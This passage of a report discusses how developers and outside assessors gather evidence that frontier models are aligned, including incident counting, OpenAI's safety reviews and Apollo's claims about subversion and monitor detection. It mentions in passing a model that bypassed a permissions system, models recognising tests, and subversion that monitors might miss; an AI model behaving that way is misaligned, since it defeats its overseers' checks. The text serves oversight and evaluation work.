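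The guidelines call for all three kinds of evidence to some degree. Developers would measure alignment with standard tests and stress tests, and stop training if a model recognised tests more often than a set limit allowed. They would look for the root causes of misaligned behaviour. People would review training data by hand, and staff would record their dissents, including ways the plan might fail. But a root cause found by reading a transcript is still a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention.

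Thezvi thinks the full list would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants an attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If only completed acts count, a better safeguard will lower the number of incidents even if the model makes just as many attempts, and a developer could mistake better containment for better alignment. Reporting attempts and completed acts separately would avoid this.

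In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released. The company relies more on containment during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains wider access. This is a sensible way to match evidence to decisions, but it means that evidence of alignment matters most in real use, where test results are hardest to apply. In internal use, OpenAI's long-running model had already shown unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

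System cards are another source of such evidence. Anthropic's cards combine test results with readings of a model's activations, as in the earlier case of the bypassed permissions system.

Outside assessors can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the details include four claims that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, will assess. Each calls for different evidence:

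| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions | Training data and records of what the training rewarded |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Many varied attempts to provoke it, with an upper bound on the rate |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Transcripts coded with a clear definition of an attempt |
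| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Known cases of subversion, to measure how many the monitors catch |

The last claim matters for the other three, since finding no subversion is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed it. Of the other assessors, Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give access to materials including training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

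Critics say the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

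The restrictions limit interpretive evidence most. Employees may know why the company dropped a test, or about odd behaviour that nobody wrote down, and an assessor who sees only the agreed records would struggle to discover either. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
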